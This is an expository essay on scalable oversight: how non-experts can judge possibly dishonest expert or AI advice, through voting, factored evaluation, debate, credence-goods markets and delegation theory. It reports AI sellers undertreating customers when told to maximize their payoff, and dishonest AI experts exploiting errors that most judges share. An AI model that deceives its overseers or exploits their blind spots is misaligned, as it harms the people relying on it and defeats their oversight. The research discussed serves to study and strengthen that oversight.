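If an argument is accepted only when judges approve every step, small error rates add up. Suppose an honest expert gives a sound argument with 20 steps, and judges wrongly reject a valid step 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the whole argument passes only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. For it to pass 90% of the time, judges could wrongly reject only about one valid step in 190.

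These extra rejections don't necessarily make the accepted arguments more reliable. Suppose a dishonest expert also gives you 20 steps, 19 of them valid, and judges miss the bad step 30% of the time. They accept the argument with probability 0.3 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 11%. If sound and unsound arguments are equally common, about 76% of the ones you accept are sound. One-step arguments would give you the same 76%, because the 19 extra valid steps reduce the chance of acceptance by the same factor for both experts.

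Having several people judge each step can reduce errors. If three people vote on every step and their errors are independent, a sound 20-step argument fails about 14% of the time instead of 64%. With five people it fails about 2% of the time, but this requires 100 judgments.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting of this kind on a much longer task. Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle in which you move disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate run of a language model and repeated it until one answer was k votes ahead. If each run is right with probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

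pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, the chance of error is about 1 in 6,900. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded replies with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may be reasoning badly too. The system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models.

The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step and somebody has defined the steps beforehand. In this puzzle, nobody was trying to mislead the model. A film-review judge who sees "kids" and "brats" is in a worse position. If 60% of judges fall for a misleading quotation, a majority of five judges will get that step wrong 68% of the time, and a larger panel will get it wrong more often. Voting removes accidental mistakes but reinforces the ones that most judges share, which a dishonest expert will look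 for.

### Whether thinking can be divided

Some critics think problems like these are unavoidable, because people in ordinary companies are bad at dividing up thought. A factory can split car assembly into small jobs once engineers have worked out how the parts fit together, but designing the car is harder to split. In a team that builds an instrument around a laser, the best answer to a laser problem may be to change the software, or to find out that the customer needs something slightly different. The engineers have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the project. Ten engineers can do this, but a hundred with a tenth of the time each probably couldn't.

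The surgery question has such connections. A judge might accurately report that LASIK seldom causes lasting dry eyes. How much this matters to you depends on whether your eyes are already dry and whether you look at a screen all day, but the judge who looked up the rate may not know either. You could add a subquestion about these facts, but somebody first has to realize that they are relevant to the rate.

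Defenders of the approach reply that a company is a poor guide to what AI systems could do. Copies of a single AI system might not compete for credit or have different aims, as employees do, and they could all use a procedure that somebody had refined once. They could also form far larger trees than any company. The critics answer that even small companies of well-meaning people have trouble coordinating, and that organizations tend to get worse as they grow. They also worry that convincing messages will travel up a large tree whether or not they are true, even if everyone in it is honest. Factored evaluation offers some protection because an opposing expert can challenge each message, but a judge with little time then has to understand the challenge.

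Critics like to cite the programming relay as evidence. In late 2018, Goldhaber and Evans had 103 volunteers work on 40 problems for a total of 48 hours, and they solved four. One of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. A participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and, a few times, spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

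That result is weaker evidence against factored evaluation than it looks. The relay tested whether people could find answers by taking turns, while in factored evaluation they compare answers that experts have already found. Goldhaber and Evans had not rigorously compared the relay with solo work, and they thought that practiced players might have done better. But players lost time catching up, as would any judge who joins in the middle. Judges in a tree avoid this only if their questions make sense without the rest of the discussion.

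*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) takes a more moderate view. Some subquestions will remain matters of judgment on which human experts disagree, such as how much evidence one experiment provides about whether an AI system is scheming. Splitting a question is still useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole. But the parts may share sources of error, which makes them hard to combine. If your judges on safety and on effectiveness relied on the same flawed trial, their agreement should not reassure you much.

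### Tests with language models as judges

Language models can now take the judges' place, which makes it easier to test different ways of splitting the work. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had models grade attempts to replicate published research. Experts had already graded the same attempts against long lists of criteria. The study measured the models' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

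When Claude Opus 4.8 judged 116 criteria in a single run, its kappa was 0.60. Giving that run as much computation as a whole panel made no difference. When Akinwande and colleagues divided the criteria among separate runs with the same total computation, kappa rose to 0.79. They also had a single run write down a supporting quotation for every criterion before answering, which worked about as well as splitting with 16 criteria but much worse with 116.

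More splitting was not always better. In one comparison, judging 32 criteria per run gave a kappa of 0.86, against 0.73 for one criterion per run, and took about one twenty-third as much input text. On 22 questions about the quality of clinical trials, splitting helped the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 but not the stronger models, which could already handle that many questions at once. Akinwande and colleagues also found no benefit from splitting when checking software changes, because a model could verify each change by reading it directly.

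These results support dividing up a long list of decisions, but the models were given far more to read than Ought's judges. Every run received the full evidence, and only the decisions were split. A patient who can't read the medical literature needs to split the reading too, and when the reading was split among Ought's judges, they lost the context that would have corrected them.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure closer to Ought's film-review experiment. They used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and gave every procedure the same evidence mixed with irrelevant passages. In the divided procedure, one model proposed quotations for or against the claim and another looked for counterevidence. A program checked that the quotations were genuine. An auditor model then judged what each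 quotation established, without knowing which side had offered it, and the program worked out the verdict from the remaining quotations.

On its own, the divided procedure gave the right verdict on 153 to 164 claims, depending on which models filled the roles. A single small model that read the evidence was right on 186, and a majority vote of five readings by that model was right on 196. The divided procedure did worse mainly because it declined to decide on almost half of the claims. When it did decide, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. Pavlíček and colleagues got more correct verdicts by using it as a second opinion, with its verdicts replacing those of the small model. This brought the total to 195, which was no better than the vote and cost about the same.

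Voting is therefore a serious alternative to splitting when a judge can read all the evidence. It helps less when no judge can, because five people who have each read 8% of a review may all have missed the same crucial passage.

*SESSE* (2026) describes a method that replaces a language model's single overall verdict with a set of subquestions, chosen based on the mistakes the model tends to make. With capable models, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a single verdict reached by step-by-step reasoning. It did worse on reasoning and programming tasks, mainly because questions about separate features of an answer could not establish whether a program would compile or a derivation was correct throughout.

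## Domains an outsider cannot check

Extra time and extra judges help when a case is too long for one person to read, but they help much less when nobody on the judge's side would understand the decisive page even if they read it.

Suppose an accountant tells you that your company paid a supplier's bill twice last year. The bank statements run to 400 pages, but anyone who can compare dates and amounts could check this, and twenty people could do it much faster. Then suppose a mathematician gives you a half-page proof of a theorem in number theory. If you have never studied the subject, you could read the proof fifty times and still not know whether the third line follows from the second, and nineteen friends who hadn't studied it either would be no help.

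Ought's film reviews were like the bank statements. The surgery question is like both examples, because there is a lot to read and much of it would be hard for you to understand.

Ambiguous outcomes also make advice hard to check. If your eyes are dry three years after the operation, you still don't know whether a better surgeon would have turned you away. A recommendation based on a flawed trial can read as smoothly as one based on a sound trial. The relevant facts may also be too scattered to quote, as they were in some of the film reviews.

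In some domains, the parts of an argument come from several fields. Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* discusses the philosopher Elijah Millgram's example of choosing the shielding for a nuclear reactor. The premises come from particle physics, the inferences from chemistry and the conclusion from nuclear engineering, so even the experts are outsiders to most of the argument.

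An outsider may also ask for something that makes no sense. In a well-known comedy sketch, a client asks an engineer to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. An engineer who cared only about getting the contract would agree to do it.

### What institutions rely on

Christiano doubts that existing institutions have solved this problem, even though people hire doctors, lawyers and mechanics every day without understanding their work. He thinks institutions almost always rely on at least one of three supports: trusted experts or a principal who understands the area, someone trusted who can follow the experts' reasoning once they explain it, or outcomes they can watch to see what works. He didn't know of any institution that did well with none of them.

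Christiano was replying to someone who thought economists must have studied the question thoroughly. He said economists usually assume the principal can eventually discover the truth or see some of the results, perhaps at a cost. For cases with no external ground truth, he knew only of negative results, which economists use to justify assuming something else.

Medicine relies mainly on trusted experts, because doctors examine and license other doctors. This doesn't fully protect patients. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. The gap is what you would expect if surgeons operate too often on patients who can't tell whether they need surgery, though doctors may also differ from other people in their health or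 their attitude to surgery. In Japan, where many doctors sell the drugs they prescribe, the profit on each drug influenced what they prescribed.

In court, a client benefits from having a judge and an opposing lawyer who can both follow the argument. The verdict alone is a poor guide to a lawyer's skill, since good lawyers lose cases and bad ones win them. A client who needs a will has less protection, because the first critical reading may come after the client is dead. Some clients pay their lawyer a share of the winnings, but that works only when success is a sum of money.

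A driver can see at once whether a repaired car runs, and so can catch a mechanic who does too little. But the driver can't tell whether the car needed all the new parts, so unnecessary repairs can go unnoticed. Dulleck and colleagues mention a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

All three examples fit Christiano's claim, and in each the customer is most exposed where the support ends. He expected such arrangements to break down quickly with powerful AI. If an AI system's reasoning is beyond every human, no human expert can vouch for it or follow the explanation, and people can judge it only by outcomes.

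### Services you cannot judge even afterwards

After a car repair or a medical treatment, you may be happy with the result and still not know whether you got what you needed. Economists call such things credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Some goods are easier to judge. You know what petrol is before you buy it, you can inspect clothes in the shop, and you find out whether a wine is good by drinking it.

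A seller of credence goods can cheat by undertreating (doing too little to solve the problem), overtreating (doing more than the problem requires) or overcharging (billing for work they didn't do). A clinic that operates on someone who would be just as well off with glasses is overtreating.

Dulleck and colleagues tested several remedies in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. In groups of four sellers and four consumers, the students could trade for 16 rounds. In each round, a consumer's problem was equally likely to be minor or serious, and the consumer didn't know which it was. The seller found out once the consumer agreed to trade. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved both kinds.

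Sellers posted a price for each treatment in advance. Consumers received 10 points minus the price if the seller solved their problem, and still had to pay if the seller didn't. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

The experiment had 16 versions, which combined four conditions in every possible way:

- Liability: the seller has to solve the problem.
- Verifiability: the seller has to charge for the treatment they actually gave.
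- Reputation: consumers can recognize sellers they have dealt with before.
- Competition: consumers can choose among four sellers instead of meeting one at random.

Without any of these, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. A consumer who expects this has a 50% chance of getting 10 points, so trading is worth 5 points minus the price. Since prices were whole numbers, the consumer should refuse to pay more than 3. At that price the seller would make 1 point, less than the 1.6 points for not trading, so in theory nobody trades.

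Verifiability should solve this. A seller who charges 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one makes 4 on either, so the seller has no reason to give the wrong one. The consumer pays 8 on average and gains 2. Liability should work equally well.

The table gives each version's efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved, beyond what they would have received for not trading.

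| | One seller | One seller, with reputation | Competing sellers | Competing sellers, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability did little or nothing on its own. Sellers almost never posted prices that would have removed their reason to cheat. With verifiability and one seller, the most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earned the seller 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. In that version, sellers undertreated 60% of customers with serious problems.

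With no protection and one seller, consumers averaged 1.00 points a round, less than they would have earned by not trading, but many kept trading. Across the two single-seller versions without liability or reputation, consumers traded 57% of the time after a successful treatment and 32% of the time after an undertreatment. They learned slowly, partly because a consumer with a minor problem never found out that the seller would have cheated them on a serious one.

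Reputation reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% when consumers had no other protection, but it didn't significantly raise efficiency. Competition lowered the average price from 7.08 to 5.35 and raised the share of consumers who traded from 45% to 73%, but it didn't make sellers more honest. However, these sellers competed only on price. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, competition helps by letting sellers examine each other's customers or expose each other's fraud, which these sellers couldn't do.

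Some sellers were honest even when cheating paid. With no protection and one seller, 27% gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

Liability is hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. The software there had a record of how serious each consumer's problem was and blocked undertreatment. A court has to find out how serious the problem was, and as Guerrero notes, deciding whether a doctor was negligent often takes another expert's judgment. The court also needs a standard of success. It could hold a surgeon liable for a botched operation, but hardly for recommending LASIK to someone who would have been slightly happier with glasses.

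### The same market with AI sellers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the competitive versions with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all the sellers and consumers. They gave some sellers no particular goal and told others to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or to maximize the two sides' total payoff. They ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination of goal and rules.

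The next table shows how often sellers undertreated serious problems when there was neither liability nor verifiability. The human figures come from the 2011 experiment.

| Sellers | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% |

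A one-sentence instruction about the seller's goal made far more difference than reputation did. However, the sellers who maximized the total payoff charged so little in these markets that they lost money on average.

The AI consumers did little to discourage cheating. In Erlei and Meub's single-round markets without liability, consumers often refused to trade. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers started buying, even from sellers who kept cheating them. They considered how high the prices were but not which treatment was more profitable for the seller.

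The study used one model. Its income figures also deserve caution, because Erlei and Meub calculate that a market should produce 12 points a round if every seller undertreats, but report about 15 for a version in which nearly every seller undertreated.

An obvious remedy is to choose what the expert wants, if you can. In experiments with people, Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found that well-meaning human experts could outcompete selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model whose goal the customers could see. When customers couldn't see the goal, they trusted AI experts less than human ones. But an instruction in a prompt shows only what someone asked the model to pursue. A judge who doubts whether training gave the model that goal still doesn't know the expert's motives.

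### A novice and two experts

If you can't judge the advice, you might try to judge the adviser. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, lists the five sources of evidence that Goldman proposed:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree with them
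- how people qualified to assess experts rate them
- what interests and biases they have
- how often they have been right before

Guerrero separates four questions that such evidence might answer: whether someone is an expert at all, whether they are more expert than their rival, whether they believe what they are telling you, and whether this particular claim is likely to be true. A surgeon's diploma helps answer the first question but is almost no help in judging whether the surgeon recommends LASIK for the fee.

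All five sources become less reliable when experts know that novices are using them. For example, Goldman thought a novice could judge the quality of an argument partly by noticing which expert always has a ready answer and which one seems rattled. Guerrero replies that a good coach can train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when the answers have no substance, and that the novice can't tell whether they do. Levy would expect well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts can debate too.

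Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose that each of five experts is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that you start with no idea of the answer. If they judge independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is about 99%. If four of them just repeat what the fifth says, it is still 70%. Levy argues that you need to know a field well to tell whether its experts are independent enough. Scientists constantly depend on each other, usually for good reasons. A biologist, for example, relies on evolutionary theory without having personally checked all of it. People who reject the consensus on climate change can therefore point to real dependence between scientists and call it groupthink, and an outsider will struggle to say how much dependence is too much.

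Qualifications can also mislead outsiders. Guerrero describes sham institutions that award credentials, ratings in which everyone is "excellent", and industries that set up their own journals. An expert with a genuine qualification in one subject can also use it to sound authoritative about another, if outsiders can't tell the two subjects apart. Professional bodies screen out many people who know nothing, but they struggle to expel members who fall short.

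Learning about the interests of two experts helps you choose between them if only one has a reason to mislead you. Often both do, and you already knew it. Every LASIK clinic wants to sell you an operation, so you learn nothing new when the surgeon discloses this on a form.

Track records are probably the best of the five. If an astronomer predicts an unusual eclipse for a certain date, anyone can watch the sky on that date. If ten friends have used the same mechanic for years, always got the best price and never had to go back with the same fault, you have good reason to trust the mechanic's skill and honesty. But many experts have no record that a novice can find and understand, and some fields are too young to have one. Guerrero adds that you need evidence of honesty as well as success, such as whether the expert has quoted people out of context or hidden unwelcome results.

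Levy concludes that these criteria can extend trust you already have but can't create it. You can choose a surgeon by relying on the opinion of medical authorities you trust, but if you trust the wrong authorities, the same method will lead you to a quack. The criteria therefore help least when you have no idea whom to trust.

Nguyen is more hopeful, because some fields have what he calls a litmus test, a kind of success that anyone can recognize. You can test a supposed expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing to a target. Planes seldom crash, which is a reason to trust aeronautical engineering and the people it ranks highly, even if you can't check their calculations. Trust in one field can also extend to the fields it depends on. For example, nuclear engineering has a litmus test and relies on theoretical physics, so working reactors are evidence for the physics.

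Nguyen cites the physician Daphne Miller's argument that laypeople have good reason to distrust nutrition science because it so often reverses its recent advice. Outsiders could misread such reversals, though, since a field that corrects its mistakes will also reverse itself.

Litmus tests are much better evidence of competence than of honesty. If everyone you know who had LASIK can now read road signs without glasses, eye surgeons evidently know how to perform the operation, but you still can't tell whether your surgeon recommends it to people who don't need it.

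### Whether money can buy expertise

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a rich buyer is hardly better off than a poor one in such a domain. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If you offer money for expertise, both real experts and pretenders will come.
2. To get what you are paying for, you have to give the money to the real experts.
3. When you can't check the results, you need some expertise of your own to tell who the real experts are.
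4. You lack that expertise, which is why you wanted to hire someone.
5. You can't simply buy it either, because pretenders also offer lessons and references, and you would have to choose among those.

Wentworth's example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in May 1774. That same year, an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and two children from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have offered a fortune for immunity, but he couldn't have distinguished Jesty from the people selling useless remedies. Wentworth adds that a buyer who hires a pretender may never notice, and so never learn from the mistake.

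The argument depends most on how much expertise you need to recognize an expert. If you need far less than the expert has, you could acquire it yourself. Wentworth accepts that a little reading rules out many of the worst candidates and that each further bit of understanding helps, but he doubts that this will let you distinguish the best experts from the mediocre ones.

In special cases, you can check an expert's ability without having any of it yourself. Suppose you are color-blind and a friend says that two balls that look identical to you are red and green. You hide them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you swapped them. Someone guessing would get this right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The test works because you know whether you swapped the balls. It shows only that your friend can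 see a difference between them, and a surgeon who passed a similar test could still give you self-interested advice.

You can pay for results instead of choosing experts, but judging the results also takes expertise, because experimenters can hide failures or try different analyses until one gives the result they want. A billionaire could promise five billion dollars for a cure for cancer, and researchers with promising ideas could borrow against the prize. Louis XV could have tested remedies by seeing who fell ill in the next outbreak, if he had started early enough and had known how to run a fair trial.

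Visible results can also be the wrong results to pay for. Somebody who opens your locks in seconds has proved that they understand locks, but burglars may come in through your windows. Defenders of this approach answer that the expert has at least saved you from studying locks, which leaves you more time to think about windows. Guerrero's more worrying example is companies that tie executives' pay to the share price, which gives the executives a reason to commit fraud. He also describes an incentive that fitted the goal well. The officials responsible for preparing a Chinese airline's computers for the year 2000 were on a plane as the year began, so they shared the passengers' risk in a way that a surgeon can't share yours.

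If you face many similar decisions and learn the right answer after each one, you can do well without knowing in advance who the experts are. Suppose 1,000 people claim to be able to answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and one of them is always right. You follow the majority each time and then drop everyone who was wrong. With each mistake, you drop at least half of those left, so you make at most nine mistakes, no matter how many questions there are. This method doesn't help a patient deciding on surgery, who faces the question once and may never learn the right answer.

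An outsider can also start with a related skill that is easier to check. One defender of this approach wanted to learn qigong but couldn't tell good teachers from frauds. He started with tai chi, a related art that has tournaments, and took lessons from a man who had taught a champion. He improved slowly, and when he met another teacher, he had just enough skill to recognize that this one was very good. In his case, money did buy the initial expertise that helped him find more.

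Wentworth also applies his argument to plans to have AI systems work out how to make more powerful ones safe. He expects that people who don't understand the problem will ask the wrong questions and accept bad answers. One critic replied that people who can't recognize a good solution are unlikely to find one themselves, so the argument counts equally against doing the work without AI. Another said that people who want to hand the problem over to AI often haven't studied it much. Both points are compatible with Wentworth's advice to learn as much as possible about the problem first.

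Finally, you could let experts police one another. You might start with a few researchers you trust, see whose work they endorse, then see whom those people endorse, and so on. This takes much less knowledge than judging the work yourself, but you have to choose the first few well, as Levy would point out. It also gives researchers a reason to trade endorsements, especially if funding depends on them, and some already trade citations. Guerrero thinks that agreement among experts is more convincing when they don't all have the same incentives. If every surgeon you consult earns more when patients choose LASIK, none of them gains by telling you that a colleague's patient only needed glasses.

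## Near-expert decisions and what a design must achieve

Checking a surgeon's record, reading a trial or two and visiting a second clinic should all beat guessing. The fourth condition, the near-expert standard, is stricter and requires your decisions to be right almost as often as those of an expert who wants what is best for you.

A design is the whole procedure by which you question, compare and pay the experts. You can measure how much it helps by how far it moves you toward the well-meaning expert:

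share of the gap closed = (accuracy with the design − accuracy alone) / (expert's accuracy − accuracy alone)

Suppose you would be right on 55% of yes-or-no questions by yourself, the expert would be right on 95%, and the design brings you to 80%. The design has closed (80 − 55) / (95 − 55) = 62.5% of the gap, but you still make four times as many mistakes as the expert, because you are wrong on 20% of questions and the expert is wrong on 5%.

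The difference matters more when there are many decisions. Over 20 independent decisions, the expert has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of making no mistakes, while you have a 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, chance. To have only twice the expert's error rate, you would need 90% accuracy, which means closing 87.5% of the gap. The OpenAI team's target of more than 90% is about this strict if its experts were right 95% of the time.

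The share can also make a good design look mediocre. If you would be right 85% of the time alone and the design brings you to 90%, it has closed only half the gap, even though you again make just twice as many mistakes as the expert. The error rates are therefore worth knowing as well as the share.

Judging "alone" is also harder to define than it seems. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that in reading experiments, a judge without experts sees less of the text than one who hears experts quote it. Part of any improvement then comes from the extra information, and simply giving the judge the quoted passages might have worked as well. Barnes and colleagues originally planned a tougher comparison, with judges who had read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped such comparisons partly because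 even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not decide reliably. A design can beat a weak baseline and still leave judges unable to decide reliably.

### Reliable on average or on every question

A design with 80% accuracy might be right 80% of the time on every question, in which case a majority vote of five independent runs would be right 94% of the time. Or it might always be right on four-fifths of questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case repeated runs would not improve its accuracy.

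The second design is also easier to exploit. Suppose it always gives the wrong decision for patients with unusually thin corneas. A clinic that notices this can advertise to those patients, and the design's accuracy on the patients who use it will fall well below 80%.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every question, while an average-case guarantee holds only on average across some mix of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case guarantee for a form of debate between two AI systems. The best earlier procedure for the same kind of problem had only an average-case guarantee, so the systems could still profit from dishonesty on a small fraction of questions.

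*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also bounds the error on each claim separately. In its procedure, a person reviews a language model's claim through a series of small checks, and the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level the person chose in advance, however the model responds. The guarantee holds only if someone knows how likely a false claim is to pass each check. You can work this out for a conference schedule, but it is much harder for a recommendation to have surgery.

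### Right answers and good reasons for them

You can also make the right decision for no good reason, as when you choose a clinic by tossing a coin and it happens to suit you. Luck averages out over many decisions, but another kind of undeserved accuracy doesn't.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a procedure they call OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who trusted it would therefore have met the OpenAI team's accuracy target, but would also have believed the model if it had lied.

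They therefore propose measuring what an expert gains by being honest. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an expert argue for it, and p₂ the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an expert argue for that. The agent score difference is log p₁ − log p₂. If the judge believes an honest expert with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the expert does better by being honest. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. One weakness is that experimenters have to tell a model to argue for the wrong answer, and a model following instructions may not lie as well as one with its own reasons to lie.

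A judge is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence should be correct. A calibrated judge may still know very little, since someone who says "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if the answer is yes half the time.

You also can't work out how confident to be in an accepted claim from an error guarantee alone. Suppose a review accepts 5% of false claims and 90% of true ones. If half of the claims that experts bring you are true, about 95% of those you accept will be true. If only one in 20 is true, fewer than half of those you accept will be. Experts who face no penalty for a failed claim have good reason to bring you many false ones.

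### Dropping one condition at a time

Each of the four conditions rules out an ordinary remedy, and the remedy comes back if you drop the condition.

If the surgeon wanted what was best for you, you could ask whether to have the operation and follow the advice. It would take five minutes, and you wouldn't need to understand the answer. If you had ten years instead of an evening, you could study eye surgery until you no longer needed the surgeon's opinion, provided you were able to learn it. If you could check the advice as you check a completed Sudoku, you could pay anyone whose answer passed, whatever their motives. If a rough answer were enough, you could ask a few friends who had had the operation, or leave the question undecided.

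When all four conditions hold, each one undermines a remedy. The surgeon's fee undermines the first, having only one free evening undermines the second, the difficulty of the medicine undermines the third, and the near-expert standard undermines the fourth. Most patients mix the remedies by reading a little, checking a few facts and partly trusting their doctor. This could well raise a patient's chance of deciding correctly from 55% to 80%, but there is no general reason to expect it to reach 95%.

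This pattern isn't a proof, because it covers only remedies that people already use, and mathematics has others. Suppose an expert you don't trust multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the work by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check, one of the examples Zhang and colleagues mention, multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the second table and then by the first, and tests whether multiplying the same column by the expert's answer gives the same result. This takes about three million multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. After ten rounds, each with a new random column, a wrong answer has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing. You can run the check without the expert's goodwill or the time to redo the work, but you do need to understand multiplication, and nobody has found a similar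 test for advice about surgery.

Some impossibility results do have proofs, but they cover less ground. Lipnowski and Ravid show that an expert paid on commission can't usefully advise you on a single proposal, but they assume that you can neither verify what the expert says nor change the commission. Li and colleagues prove a limit on procedures that treat human judgment as a black box. Such a procedure can ask a person questions but can't use any knowledge of how the person's answers fit together. They use a number ρ to measure how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts. If even the best way of breaking a question down has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a flawed part takes on the order of ρᵈ human judgments. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000. They take this as a reason to look for procedures that use knowledge of how a person's answers fit together.

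### Letting a misaligned expert decide

The easiest remedy is to let the expert decide, and this can work even when the expert doesn't share all your aims. For example, people let advisers manage their investments even though they would rather not pay the advisers' fees. Letting the expert decide also worked well in Crawford and Sobel's model when the expert was mildly biased, but that model has only one kind of decision and assumes you know the bias.

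In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case in which you are unsure what the expert believes and wants. They say you "value" an expert if, for every decision you might face, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing any of the options yourself.

If the expert shares your values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues applies. You value the expert exactly when you "totally trust" them, which means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

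E(X | the expert expects X to be at least t) ≥ t,

where the expectation on the left is yours. For example, if you learn that the surgeon expects you to get at least eight good years from the operation, you must then expect at least eight yourself.

The condition is stricter if the expert's values may differ from yours. Herrmann and colleagues prove that you value the expert if and only if the expert strictly prefers one option to another whenever you would after learning exactly what the expert believes and wants, whatever those beliefs and wants turn out to be. Delegating everything therefore requires nearly perfect alignment.

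The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that you should make yourself. Suppose your surgeon might be a fee-seeker, and that if you knew they were one, you would choose glasses but they would choose to operate. Now consider two options that give you the same thing if the surgeon is honest. If the surgeon is a fee-seeker, the first gives you glasses and the second gives you the operation. Letting the surgeon choose can't help you if they are honest and hurts you if they aren't, so you should choose the first option yourself.

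The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- You and the expert both have probabilities for a finite set of possible states, update them by Bayes' rule and maximize expected utility.
- The expert is certain of their own beliefs and values.
- An expert who is indifferent between two options might choose either.
- There are two fixed outcomes, one of which you strictly prefer.
- For any two options and any event, there is a third option that gives you the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't.

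The last assumption matters most, because it guarantees that the awkward decision exists. Patients don't face such a decision in practice, since nobody offers them surgery on the condition that their surgeon is a fee-seeker. The theorem is therefore more worrying for an AI system that would take over a very wide range of decisions than for a surgeon who only advises on eyes. Herrmann and colleagues accept that real AI systems rarely maximize expected utility so neatly, but argue that if broad delegation is this demanding when the expert is rational and easy to understand, it will be even harder when the expert is opaque.

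Delegating one kind of decision to an expert can make sense even if you don't fully agree with them. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, you think there is a 50% chance of rain, and somebody will offer you a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and −x if it doesn't. The expert will say the chance of rain is either 60% or 40%. You believe they are far too cautious, and that it always rains when they say 60% and never when they say 40%. You never do worse by letting them decide, whatever x is, and you do better if x is between 0.4 and 0.6. But if x is 0.9 and they say 60%, you would want the bet and they would refuse it. The same can happen when you disagree about values rather than beliefs.

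Suppose the operation suits half of all patients, and a surgeon operates on all of them and on a fifth of the rest. The surgeon is then wrong about 10% of patients. If an unnecessary operation is as bad as a missed one, a patient who would be right 55% of the time alone should let the surgeon decide. If it is ten times as bad, the patient should keep the glasses without asking the surgeon. Counting a missed operation as one unit of harm, refusing every operation does 50 units of harm per 100 patients, and the surgeon's mistakes do 100. The two are equal when an unnecessary operation is five times as bad as a missed one. Herrmann and colleagues generalize this kind of calculation by weighting each mistake by how bad it is for you and how likely you are to face that decision.

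They also consider that an expert may have access to better options than you do. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open only three boxes, while Bob can open those and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.9. Alice should let Bob act for her even if he keeps 1 for himself each time. Bob's greater access can also make delegation worse if his extra boxes contain large losses.

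You can also learn by trial and error whether to delegate a kind of decision you face often, but Herrmann and colleagues note that this method becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

This does not justify handing the decision to an expert who cares only about the score. The calculation for the surgeon worked because the surgeon's choices depended at least partly on what suited the patient. If an expert's choices lack that kind of dependence, the rewards have to create it.

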